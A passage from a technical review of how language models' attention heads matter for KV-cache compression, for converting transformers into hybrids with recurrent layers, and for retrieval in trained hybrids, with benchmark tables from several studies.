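| Learning from many examples | 49 | 38 | under 36 |
| Questions about long documents | 60 | 49 | under 35 |
| Summaries | 63 | 59 | 49 |
| Turning web pages into tables | 87 | 83 | 97 |
| Travel planning | 91 | 93 | over 98 |

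PyramidKV gives all the heads in a layer the same cache budget, with smaller budgets in higher layers. The version used here has the end of the prompt available while it reads each part of the text, so it can keep what is needed to answer the question. It does best when the answer depends on a few relevant passages or on the general content, and worst when the model has to find exact items or process most of the input.

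No method saves much memory on travel planning. The prompts average only 6,000 tokens and fit in the first chunk the model processes, so the methods can't drop anything until the model starts generating. Accuracy still fell with 70% of heads compressed, from 55 to 38 with PruLong and to 22 with DuoAttention. Since the compressed heads could attend to the whole prompt, most of this loss probably arises while the model generates its plan of about 3,000 tokens. Du and colleagues found a similar weakness in DuoAttention on reasoning models.

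### How the 2024 methods compare on newer models

*SGD-KV* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) compared several methods on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find particular items in a long conversation. Each method kept 25% of the cache. AdaKV was the only one that doesn't rank heads in advance. It divides each layer's cache budget among heads according to their attention on the current text.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, 8K tokens | Qwen3-32B, 64K | Qwen2.5-7B-1M, 128K | Qwen2.5-7B-1M, 1M |
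| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 79.2 | 46.4 | 96.4 | 43.3 |
| AdaKV | 26.5 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 11.0 |
| DuoAttention | 76.2 | 28.4 | 89.8 | 24.7 |
| HeadKV | 78.2 | 34.9 | 74.8 | 28.9 |
| SGD-KV | 77.1 | 40.1 | 87.2 | 34.2 |

A fixed ranking of heads is still useful, but the best one depends on the model and the length of the text. DuoAttention beats HeadKV by 15 points in one column and trails it in the other three. SGD-KV ranks heads by how strongly they attend to a keyword in the source while the model writes that keyword in a summary. Liu and colleagues call these summarisation heads, although the score is still close to a copying test. Their method loses nine of 43 points at a million tokens, although they say it preserves accuracy up to that length.

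HeadKV's result depends on having the question available during compression. When Liu and colleagues withheld it, the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 74.8 to 52.6.

Most newer methods no longer divide heads into two fixed kinds. In *LKV*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) learn a separate cache budget for each KV head and report almost no loss on LongBench with 15% of the cache. They attribute more of the gain to the budgets than to the choice of tokens within each head. *ChampionKV* (2026) sets budgets from the current input instead of using precomputed head scores.

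Models still lose accuracy when the cache is very small. *CateKV* (2026) found that DuoAttention's accuracy drops noticeably when fewer than 30% of heads keep a full cache. In *RestoreKV* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 38.2 on a set of retrieval tasks with 4,000 tokens of text when KVzip kept 5% of its cache. Training the model to add a compact record of the lost information raised the score to 73.2 with the same total memory.

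### Why a compressed head may still be needed

When a model works well with most heads compressed, it can do without those heads' access to distant text on the tasks tested. The heads themselves may still be needed, because they attend to the sinks and recent tokens and write to the residual stream, which helps prepare the input for the full-cache heads above them.

Restricting a head can have a very different effect from removing it. Xiao and colleagues compressed half the KV heads of Llama-3-70B, and its score on a set of Python tasks fell from 47.9 to 47.1. When Wu and colleagues masked 100 random heads in Mistral-7B, about a tenth of the total, its GSM8K score with written reasoning fell by more than half. The models and tests differ, so the sizes of the losses aren't directly comparable, but most of the heads masked in Mistral would not have qualified as retrieval heads either.

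For example, the gather head in Llama-3.1-8B needs only a short window, so a method like DuoAttention could rank it near the bottom, even though the pruned Llama needed it for MMLU.

Compressed heads may also attend to more of the text than their nominal window. DuoAttention processes a prompt in chunks, and a compressed head discards distant tokens only after each chunk, so within a chunk it can attend to everything earlier. Xiao and colleagues used chunks of 32,000 tokens in their long-text tests, enough to hold most LongBench documents whole. They processed the last 50 tokens of each prompt with the small caches, but by then the compressed heads had already helped build the representations of the text. When Bhaskar and colleagues reduced the chunks from 32,000 to 8,000 tokens, DuoAttention and PruLong lost up to 20% of their performance on some tasks.

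A ranking made for cache compression is therefore a poor guide to which heads an engineer can delete or replace with recurrent ones. It identifies heads that need distant tokens, but a low-ranked head may still do essential work on nearby tokens. The selected heads also operate under unusually favourable conditions in cache compression, because every component that prepares their input keeps its original weights.

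## Converting a trained transformer while keeping selected heads

Conversion keeps a few attention heads, replaces the others with recurrent heads, which store no individual tokens, and retrains the model so that the two kinds work together. This is a bigger change than compressing a head's cache, which removes access to distant text but still lets the head attend precisely to recent tokens. Conversion is the most direct test of the argument for keeping a few heads, because the kept heads depend on input that comes partly from the replacements.

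Two studies from 2026 converted small transformers by choosing which individual attention heads to keep, whereas most other conversions keep or replace whole layers. Bick and colleagues kept as few as ten heads, using a method they call retrieval-aware distillation. Tan and colleagues at Alibaba usually kept a quarter of the heads in their method, HydraHead.

### Training the replacements

A recurrent head also uses queries, keys and values, so it can start with the weights of the head it replaces. But it combines them differently and has to learn to produce similar results. Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, introduced a training method for this called MOHAWK. The original model is the teacher, the converted model is the student, and training has three stages:

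1. Matrix orientation. On a text of $T$ tokens, a head's attention weights form a $T \times T$ matrix. One can also write a recurrent head's weights on earlier tokens as such a matrix, and training brings the two as close together as possible:

$$\min_{\phi} \left\lVert M_{\text{teacher}}(u) - M_{\text{student}}(u; \phi) \right\rVert_F$$

Here $u$ is the output of the teacher's previous layer, $\phi$ stands for the weights being trained, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries.

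2. Hidden-state alignment. Each replacement layer learns to give the same output as the original layer when both receive the teacher's input.

3. Distillation. The student takes over the teacher's other weights, including the feed-forward blocks, and learns to predict the same next-token probabilities.

In the first two stages, each layer receives the teacher's intermediate results, so one layer's errors don't affect another. Only the third stage trains the layers together.

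The table shows what each stage added when Bick and colleagues converted Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 24 layers. The scores are averages over six tests, and the original model scored 64.9.

| Stages used | No attention layers kept | Four attention layers kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 only | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| 3 only | 54.5 | 60.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| All three | 62.7 | 64.0 |

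Matching layers separately was enough for some tasks but not others. After stage 2 alone, the version without attention layers scored 75.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and stage 3 did not improve that score. On LAMBADA, where the model must use a passage to predict its last word, stage 3 raised the score from 18.9 to 50.6.

### Ten heads out of 512

For retrieval-aware distillation, Bick and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers with 32 query heads each. They ranked the heads by ablating them one at a time on the dictionary test, kept the top $k$ and replaced the rest with a variant of Mamba-2. In layers with both attention and recurrent heads, they rescaled the attention outputs to match the mean and variance of the recurrent outputs.

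They skipped matrix orientation and trained on 12 billion tokens, half from educational web pages and half from mathematical text. The table shows results on the tests they class as retrieval-heavy, including SWDE, which tests fact extraction from web pages. The last column gives each model's average as a percentage of the original model's.

| Attention heads kept | LAMBADA | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Dictionary | Share of original |
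| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.7 | 39.2 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 66.0 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| 10 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 55.0 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 72.5 | 99.3 | 95.8 |
| 40 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 71.1 | 99.4 | 95.4 |
| All 512, retrained | 56.0 | 45.0 | 35.8 | 75.3 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Original model | 60.1 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 78.6 | 99.3 | 100 |

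Keeping ten heads, 2% of the total, restores most of what the recurrent version lacks. The 95% figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes the dictionary test, which was also used to select the heads, and GSM8K, where the student beat the original. The student probably did better on GSM8K because it trained on mathematical text and had Llama-3.1-8B as a second teacher. On the other three tests, the ten-head model kept about 91% of the original's average score. About half of that loss also appeared when the researchers retrained a model with all 512 heads, so missing attention accounts for only the other half.

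Converting a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 336 heads gave similar results. The converted model reached 52.1% of the original's average score with no attention heads and 96.4% with ten. Its MMLU score rose more gradually, from 51.9 with no heads to 55.4 with ten and 57.0 with thirty, compared with 60.1 for the original.

The top 20 heads in Llama are spread over 11 layers. Layers 5, 8 and 10 have three each, layers 0, 4 and 7 have two each, and layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11 have one each. None is in the last four of the model's 16 layers. Bick and colleagues describe the important heads as clustering in the upper layers, especially 8 to 10, but those three layers are 53% to 67% of the way up.

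The lower part of the ranking is probably unreliable, since only 1.8 percentage points of accuracy separate the tenth head from the twentieth. Accuracy on the ranking test was 6.1% without the top head, 15.0% without the tenth, 16.8% without the twentieth and 18.1% without the fortieth. Because these figures level off, the intact model probably scored little more than 18% on this version of the test.

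Training also changed which heads mattered. Bick and colleagues took the hybrid with 20 attention heads and removed each head in turn. Removing any one of 11 attention heads lowered accuracy on the dictionary test to below 70%. Removing either of the two kept in layer 4 left accuracy at about 80%, although one of them had ranked second in the original model.

Five of the 492 recurrent heads were also critical by this standard, and removing one of them, in layer 9, reduced accuracy to 1.6%. So the kept attention heads cannot retrieve on their own. This may be because linear-attention layers help build the query that the attention heads use, as *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports for hybrid models.

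### What the memory savings assume

Ten query heads are 2% of Llama's 512, but the original model stores keys and values for only 128 KV heads. The hybrid stores a separate set for each kept head, so its cache is 10/128, or 7.8%, of the original size. The recurrent states add a fixed amount. For a text of $T$ tokens, Bick and colleagues calculate these totals in kilobytes:

| Model | Memory (KB) |
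| --- | --- |
| Ten attention heads | $492 + 2.5\,T$ |
| Full attention in a quarter of the layers | $3{,}072 + 8\,T$ |
| Full attention in half of the layers | $2{,}048 + 16\,T$ |
| Original Llama-3.2-1B | $32\,T$ |

They summarise this as five to six times less memory than comparable hybrids. At 128 tokens, the ten-head model uses about a fifth as much memory as the hybrid with a quarter of its layers. At 4,096 tokens, it saves sixfold over the hybrid with half of its layers, but 3.3-fold over the one with a quarter.

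These figures are also for a much smaller recurrent state than the one behind the 95% result. Bick and colleagues reasoned that recurrent heads need large states mainly to compensate for missing retrieval, so they kept 20 attention heads and reduced the state size from 64 to 8. The model's average fell from 95.8% to 90.0% of the original's, and to 81.0% at a state size of 4. This partly supports their reasoning, but the loss of almost six points at a state size of 8 is not negligible.

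With a state size of 64, the ten-head model would still use only about 40% as much memory as the quarter-layer hybrid at 4,096 tokens, but slightly more at 128 tokens. The savings on short texts therefore come entirely from the smaller state, which other hybrids might also tolerate.

### Choosing heads by patching in Qwen3-1.7B

HydraHead converts Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 query heads (16 in each of 28 layers). Tan and colleagues ranked the heads by activation patching. They ran the model on a needle test with an altered answer, then inserted each head's output from that run into a run on the original test.

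They held the outputs of later attention heads fixed, so they measured only each head's direct effect. They then used path patching to find earlier heads that act through the heads already identified. A head's retrieval score is the larger of its direct and indirect effects, multiplied by the share of five needle tests in which the head matters. If the direct effect is 0.03, the indirect effect is 0.05, and the head matters in four of the five tests, it scores 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The final ranking weights this score equally with a similar score for general ability.

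For retrieval, 29 heads (6.5%) had an effect of at least 0.01, the threshold for calling a head critical, and 407 had an effect below 0.005. Knocking out the top few heads reduced needle accuracy from nearly perfect to a small fraction, while knocking out the same number of random heads reduced it much less.

By default, HydraHead keeps 112 query heads, a quarter of the total, and replaces the rest with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design with a forget gate and the delta rule. The two kinds produce outputs of very different sizes. In the last layer, the recurrent outputs were up to 6.2 times as large. HydraHead therefore brings each head's output $o_h$ to a common scale and multiplies it by a learned number $\gamma_h$:

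$$\tilde{o}_h = \gamma_h\, \frac{o_h}{\text{RMS}(o_h)}$$

where RMS is the square root of the average squared entry. Without any normalisation, the score for finding a single needle in 16,000 to 32,000 tokens fell from 98.7 to 85.1. Adding the learned numbers helped mainly on longer texts.

Training follows HALO, which Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* to convert whole layers. Each layer first learns to reproduce the original layer's output (0.3 billion tokens). The whole model then learns from the teacher's predictions (1 billion tokens) and finally trains on ordinary next-token prediction with texts of 16,384 tokens (another 1 billion tokens).

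HydraHead modifies the attention heads it keeps by removing their rotary position embedding, scaling their attention scores according to position and adding a learned gate to their outputs. It also gives the recurrent heads position embeddings and their own keys and values. With a fixed set of attention heads, these and related changes raised the single-needle score from 35.3 to 85.6. Choosing the heads by patching then raised it to 98.7, so the design of the heads mattered more on this test than which ones were kept.

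### Chosen, random and evenly spread heads

Tan and colleagues compared five ways to choose 112 heads. The original model had a hard reasoning score of 54.0, which is its average across MMLU, GSM8K, a set of Python tasks and BIG-Bench Hard.

| How the heads were chosen | One needle, 16K–32K tokens | One needle, 64K–256K tokens | Hard reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same four positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 28.7 |
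| Four at random in every layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.9 |
| At random from the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| The four highest-ranked in every layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 31.9 |
| The highest-ranked in the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |

The ranking accounts for only part of the gap between 98.7 and 59.4. Choosing four heads at random in each layer scored 87.1 on the shorter texts, about 12 points below choosing them by rank. On the longer texts, the difference was 16 points. The ranking still gave a clear advantage, although it was based on the same five kinds of needle test as the evaluation.

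Tan and colleagues suggest that choosing heads at random from the whole model did badly because it can leave some layers with no attention heads. When 112 heads are chosen across 28 layers, the chance of this happening is only about one in four, though an unlucky draw may still explain part of the low score.

Bick and colleagues compared their ten heads with several evenly spaced layouts of whole layers, but they did not test random heads. The table also shows how many of their top 20 heads each layout contains.

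| Llama layers with full attention | Heads kept | Of the top 20 | Share of original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten chosen heads only | 10 | 10 | 95.0 |
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | 128 | 4 | 98.3 |
| 0, 5, 10, 15 | 128 | 8 | 97.8 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 128 | 7 | 96.3 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 128 | 4 | 92.9 |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | 128 | 5 | 89.3 |
| 4, 9, 14 | 96 | 3 | 95.5 |
| 1, 6, 11 | 96 | 3 | 82.1 |

The ten chosen heads beat several layouts with about ten times as many, which is good evidence that the selection is efficient. However, three of the five layouts that kept a quarter of the heads scored higher than the ten, and the best of these lacked 16 of the 20 top-ranked heads. Bick and colleagues think a layout does well when it happens to include important heads, but the layout that kept heads in layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 scored lowest of the five even though it included the top-ranked head. Retraining probably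 lets other heads take over retrieval, so a model may not need the particular heads it used before.

### How few heads are enough

Tan and colleagues also tried keeping fewer attention heads, with recurrent-to-attention ratios of 3:1, 7:1 and 9:1. For each ratio, they tested a version that had to keep at least one attention head in every layer. In the multi-key test, the text contains several similar needles with different labels.

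| Ratio | One in every layer | One needle, 16K–32K | One needle, 64K–256K | Multi-key, 16K–32K | Hard reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3:1 | No | 98.7 | 81.7 | 38.4 | 31.7 |
| 3:1 | Yes | 96.3 | 83.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| 7:1 | No | 81.4 | 58.1 | 17.9 | 27.8 |
| 7:1 | Yes | 88.7 | 81.0 | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| 9:1 | No | 89.1 | 60.6 | 18.7 | 26.0 |
| 9:1 | Yes | 90.1 | 72.7 | 21.1 | 28.9 |

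At 7:1, one head per layer raised the long-text needle score by 23 points. At 9:1, the unrestricted ranking leaves nearly half the layers without attention heads. The rule must therefore swap about a dozen of the 45 highest-ranked heads for lower-ranked ones, and every score still improves. (On the shorter single-needle tests, the unrestricted 9:1 model beat the 7:1 model by almost eight points, so some of these differences may be chance.)

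A ratio of 9:1 leaves more attention heads than the 29 that patching marked as critical, yet multi-key retrieval falls by about half. Tan and colleagues suggest that their ranking may be incomplete or that the training can't yet preserve abilities with so few heads. The first explanation is plausible because patching one head at a time misses backup heads. The benefit of covering every layer suggests another cause as well, since it comes from heads ranked as unimportant.

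The two studies differ widely on how many heads are enough. Keeping 10% was too few in Qwen, while 2% seemed nearly sufficient in Llama. Bick and colleagues trained for about five times as many tokens, on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and used no long-text benchmarks. They showed that ten heads can restore retrieval from fairly short texts, which is easier than finding one of several similar needles in 32,000 tokens.

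### "Deeper layers" and "scattered"

Tan and colleagues describe the critical heads both as concentrated in deeper layers and as scattered across layers. These descriptions are compatible because the nine layers they list as containing both critical and replaceable heads are layers 19 to 27, the last nine in the model. This mix is a good reason to choose individual heads rather than whole layers, but it doesn't show that critical heads are scattered through the whole model.

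Qwen's listed layers begin 70% of the way up the network, while Llama's top 20 heads end at 73%. This difference may come from the tests as well as the models. Patching for direct effects favours late heads, although path patching recovers some earlier ones. The Llama ranking instead reflects total effects.

Even if Qwen's critical heads are in the last third of its layers, it is a mistake to keep full attention only there and convert everything below. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a result from the same model. One variant of its selection method kept full attention in layers 20, 21 and 23 to 27, which are seven of the nine layers that Tan and colleagues list. This variant scored 44.9 on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks, compared with 74.5 for a better choice of seven layers and 87.7 for the original model.

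The variant scored each layer using the original model's intermediate results, so the scores did not account for the errors that build up when the first 20 layers are all recurrent. Lan and colleagues' full method, FlashMorph2, instead tests complete hybrids during selection. HydraHead does better than might be expected from the top-heavy variant's result, presumably because some of its 112 heads are in lower layers.

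Two other experiments support this. When Chen and colleagues spaced seven attention layers evenly through the upper half of Qwen3-1.7B, the model scored 42.5 on needle tests with 8,000 tokens. It scored 78.1 when the layers were spaced through the whole model and 94.9 when they were chosen by HALO's method. In the Phi-1.5 conversion, Bick and colleagues found that keeping the last four attention layers gave the smallest mismatch before training but the lowest score afterwards (62.2, against 64.0 for the best layout). A converted model can therefore need attention heads in lower layers even when the important heads were deep in the original model.

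### Whole layers or single heads

HALO replaces one layer at a time and divides the loss in recall by the loss in common-sense performance. It keeps the quarter of the layers with the highest ratios. (The formula measures each loss relative to the best result for any layer. The layer whose replacement hurts common sense least therefore has a denominator of almost zero, and HALO is almost certain to keep it.)

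Tan and colleagues compared this approach with their own and two others, with the same training budget for each. The cache column shows cache size at 16,000 tokens as a share of the original.

| Design | Cache | One needle, 16K–32K | One needle, 64K–256K | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers chosen by HALO, with lightning attention | 0.25 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 6.6 |
| Layers chosen by HALO, with Gated DeltaNet | 0.25 | 47.6 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
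| HydraHead, 3:1 | 0.35 | 98.5 | 87.5 | 23.1 |
| Both kinds of attention in every layer | 1.00 | 93.2 | 60.4 | 32.7 |
| 4,096-token window plus Gated DeltaNet in every layer | 0.25 | 20.8 | 3.7 | 50.1 |

Lightning attention is a simpler recurrent design whose forget factors do not depend on the text. With Gated DeltaNet, which HydraHead also uses, the layer-wise hybrid did far worse.

HydraHead beats the layer-wise hybrids on all three tests, but its cache is 40% larger. Qwen3-1.7B has two query heads for each KV head, so keeping a quarter of the query heads takes between 25% and 50% of the full cache, depending on how many of them share a KV head. The 7:1 version makes a fairer comparison because its cache can't exceed 25%. With at least one attention head per layer, it averaged 54.3 on the needle tests, compared with 55.6 for the better layer-wise hybrid, and scored 29.5 on hard reasoning,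 compared with 19.8. Choosing individual heads seems to preserve more reasoning and about as much retrieval for the same memory.

### Why multi-step problems suffer first

The original Qwen3-1.7B solved 69.5% of GSM8K problems. After short training, HydraHead solved only 23.1%, despite nearly perfect scores on single-needle retrieval up to 32,000 tokens. One reason for the gap is that finding a single needle is an easy test, so the score overstates how well the model retrieves. On multi-key retrieval, HydraHead scored 37.1, compared with 96.0 for the original.

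Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern on tasks that don't require long written answers. In their Qwen3-1.7B hybrid with the best average score, the needle score fell from 99.5 to 84.8, and the score for following a value through a chain of variables fell from 95.7 to 58.8. Keeping evenly spaced layers instead gave a higher score on the second task, 63.3.

The sliding-window model in the table almost never found distant needles, yet it solved twice as many GSM8K problems as HydraHead. The GSM8K prompts fit within its 4,096-token window, so every layer could still attend precisely to the whole problem. HydraHead removes that ability from three-quarters of its heads. This suggests that much of the lost reasoning depends on precise attention to nearby text in many heads at once, and a test for distant retrieval isn't designed to select those heads.

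Ordinary benchmarks can hide this loss. Chen and colleagues report that their converted Qwen3-1.7B averaged 55.9 on common-sense tests, compared with 58.5 for the original. When Tan and colleagues tested the released model, it solved 4.9% of GSM8K problems.

### What retraining restores

Longer training recovers much of the lost performance. Tan and colleagues trained HydraHead on more than 15 billion tokens of carefully filtered text, up from 2.3 billion in the main comparisons. Its multi-key score on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens rose to 93.4, and its GSM8K score rose to 52.8. Its average for hard reasoning reached 50.6, compared with 54.0 for the original model.

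The results behind that average varied widely by benchmark. HydraHead scored 0.3 points above the original on MMLU, 4.2 above on Python tasks and 1.5 below on BIG-Bench Hard, but it was still 16.6 below on GSM8K. The data changed along with the amount of training, and the comparison doesn't include an original Qwen model trained on the same text, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from repairing the conversion and how much from better data.

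Retraining also affects which parts are worth keeping. When Lan and colleagues froze the model's weights during selection, their method chose layers 0, 1, 2 and 26 instead of layers 6, 17, 19 and 20. After identical training, the model with those layers scored 69.6 on RULER, compared with 74.5 for the original selection. The layers that mattered most in the original model were therefore not the best ones to keep. Similarly, the second-ranked head in Llama no longer mattered much after conversion. A ranking of heads is a useful starting point, but the converted model still needs to be tested.

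### What the small models leave untested

The head-by-head conversions used models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues converted Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, but only by whole layers. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy among heads may change in larger models. This could make conversion easier, if other heads can take over more readily, or make single-head rankings less reliable, if backup heads hide the importance of more heads. In either case, the percentages of heads kept in the small models are not safe targets for larger ones.

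Neither head-wise study tests answers thousands of tokens long. GSM8K solutions take only a few steps, and converted models already lose accuracy on them. The training text is mostly web pages, which Chen and colleagues warn may weaken instruction following and alignment behaviour learned after pretraining. They consider this problem common to existing methods for converting models into hybrids. Retrieval and school mathematics tests would not detect such a change.

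## What the attention heads of a hybrid need from its other layers

When Bick and colleagues removed a single recurrent head from their converted Llama, the model almost stopped retrieving, even though all 20 of its attention heads remained. That could be a side effect of converting an already trained transformer. Hybrids trained from scratch are better evidence because their attention and recurrent layers learned to work together from the start.

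Two studies of such hybrids seem to disagree. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, concluded that retrieval depends only on attention. A year later, *Who Asks, Who Answers* reported that recurrent layers determine what the attention heads retrieve.

### Retrieval with the attention switched off

Michalak and Abreu tested RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. The RecurrentGemma models have one attention layer for every two recurrent layers, and each attention layer has a window of 2,048 tokens. Jamba has four full-attention layers among its 32. The needle test used texts of up to 4,096 tokens and gave partial credit for incomplete answers.

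In each attention layer, they kept $k$ heads and set the output of the others to zero. They chose the heads with the lowest entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the head's attention weight on token $t$. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10 bits, and one that attends to a single token has an entropy of zero.

With no attention heads left, both RecurrentGemma models scored zero and Jamba scored about 3%. Repeating the text and the question, which can help purely recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. But keeping a few heads per layer preserved much of it. Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025) had already found in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval* that RecurrentGemma-2B needs only two of the ten heads in each layer. Jamba's score declined slowly as $k$ fell from 27 to six, then dropped sharply.

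The paper's best-known result, from Jamba with five of 32 heads kept per layer, is that 15% of heads preserve near-perfect retrieval and 84% of MMLU performance. The 84% appears to be the needle test result instead. *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers* (Michalak, 2025) reports relative losses of 16.4% on the needle test and 7.4% on MMLU for this setting, which means the model kept about 93% of its MMLU score. Without any attention, its MMLU score fell by about 42 points, almost to the level of guessing.

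The method also picks these 15% of heads while the model is running, so they are not a fixed set that an engineer could keep. It has to compute every head's attention weights before it can rank them. Low entropy is a doubtful criterion, since a head that attends only to an attention sink would rank first. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Jamba lost 9.1 points with the selected heads and only 6.6 with no attention. Michalak and Abreu take this as a sign that their selection method could be better.

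*Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers* is the bachelor's thesis from which the paper came, and it covers the same three models, so it is not an independent check of the result. The university's archive received it on 1 September 2025, before the paper appeared at a workshop.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Michalak and Abreu also restricted RecurrentGemma-2B's attention separately during prompt processing and answer generation. The table gives some of the needle scores.

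| Attention while reading | Attention while writing | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 50.3 |
| Unrestricted | Everything except the needle | 3.7 |
| Unrestricted | Needle only | 85.7 |
| Everything except the needle | Needle only | 53.0 |
| Needle only | Needle only | 18.2 |
| None | Needle only | 17.0 |
| None | Unrestricted | 68.8 |

They conclude that the model must be able to attend to the needle while writing, and to enough of the surrounding text in at least one of the two phases. The exact weights also matter. When every needle token got the same weight during writing, the score was again 3.7%.

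The last row is the most informative about the recurrent layers. With attention off during reading, only the recurrent layers and feed-forward blocks processed the prompt, yet the attention heads could still find the needle afterwards. The other layers had evidently given them keys and values they could use. (This is hard to square with another result for the same model, whose score fell to about 20% as soon as a few heads were removed in both phases.)

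### One memory at a time in newer hybrids

Michalak and Abreu point out that switching off attention gives every later layer unfamiliar input, which may be part of why the recurrent layers fail. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They let the model read a text normally, deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state, and then had it process the question with all its layers working.

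One task was to look up a word in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries. In another, the text was an instruction to answer only in a certain language, and the question that followed was in English. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Lookup: both memories | Cache only | State only | Language: both memories | Cache only | State only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
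| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 89 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 100 | 64 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 99 | 94 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 77 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 99 | 99 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 72 |
| Jamba2-3B | 59 | 77 | 0 | 63 | 7 | 55 |

This gives much broader support to the claim that exact retrieval in hybrids goes through attention. The recurrent state seems to keep the gist of a text. After reading lists of related words, such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its recurrent state wrongly said for 87% of them that a missing related word, such as "sleep", had been on the list. It made this mistake for 10% of lists when the missing word was unrelated to the others.

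With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language 90% of the time but almost never used it. A needle test would not detect this failure, so an engineer who checked only retrieval could damage the recurrent layers' ability to carry instructions without noticing.

Because an empty memory is also unfamiliar to the model, Afendulev and colleagues ran a second test that combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99% of answers had the dictionary value from the text that supplied the cache and the language of the text that supplied the state. The separation was weaker in Falcon-H1-34B, where about 72% of answers followed this pattern.

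Hybrids use both of their memories, attention and the recurrent state, to answer realistic questions. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about long documents. The model answered 30.2% correctly with both memories, 20.2% when information from the document could reach the question only through attention, and 5.1% when it could reach it only through the recurrent state. With attention alone, the model kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answer appeared word for word in the document, and 46% on the others.

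These cache-only tests all keep the recurrent layers. The layers lose their stored state from the text, but they still process the question, and that processing is essential.

### How recurrent layers build the query

*Who Asks, Who Answers* examines hybrids from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, and the task is to retrieve one value. In Qwen3.5-9B, groups of three recurrent layers alternate with single attention layers. After removing the model's upper layers and taking the answer from those that remain, retrieval stays at chance unless layer 19 is included. This attention layer is the first to look up the answer, and the paper calls it the reader.

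For a question about mango, retrieval works roughly like this:

1. Encode. Layers 0 to 2 put the identity of each token, such as "mango" or "wood", into a form that later layers can use.
2. Address. Layers 16 to 18 process the question, and their recurrent state comes to hold the key to look up, "mango".
3. At the last position of the prompt, these layers write that key into the residual stream.
4. The reader turns it into a query, which matches the mango entry, and copies "wood".

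The evidence for the Encode step is that accuracy fell from 100% to 1% when the attention-like part of those three recurrent layers was set to zero and their feed-forward blocks were left in place. Zeroing that part in layer 0 alone reduced accuracy to 5%. But replacing the three layers with a fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, restored accuracy to 100%, so Encode doesn't need to combine information from different tokens for this task. It does more in ordinary text, where the replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

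To test the Address step, the researchers ran two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about banana and the other about ginger. They copied the output of layers 16 to 18 at the last position from the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. In 99% of pairs, the model then gave the value for banana. Copying only the recurrent state that these layers held before the last token worked equally often. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers never worked.

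Another experiment tested the reader's query and keys separately. With both unchanged, the right entry received about 230 times as much attention as a typical wrong one (a geometric average, calculated from the paper's logarithmic score). When the query came from a run without the Address layers, the ratio fell to about four, and the right entry ranked first in only about half of the prompts. When only the keys came from that run, the ratio was still about 120 and the right entry always ranked first, so the Address layers mainly prepare the query.

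Only some models can manage without their Address layers. The table shows results for six Qwen3.5 models, and the removal results are averages over three prompt formats. In the two largest models, several groups of recurrent layers serve as Address layers, and the researchers removed or replaced the outputs of these groups together.

| Model | Accuracy without Address layers (%) | Answers redirected by copying (%) |
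| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34 | 75 |

In the 9B model, later attention layers can recover the answer using weaker traces of the key. The 35B model is less robust than the 27B model, so larger size doesn't guarantee a backup. (It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, which may have something to do with it.)

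### Why the findings are compatible

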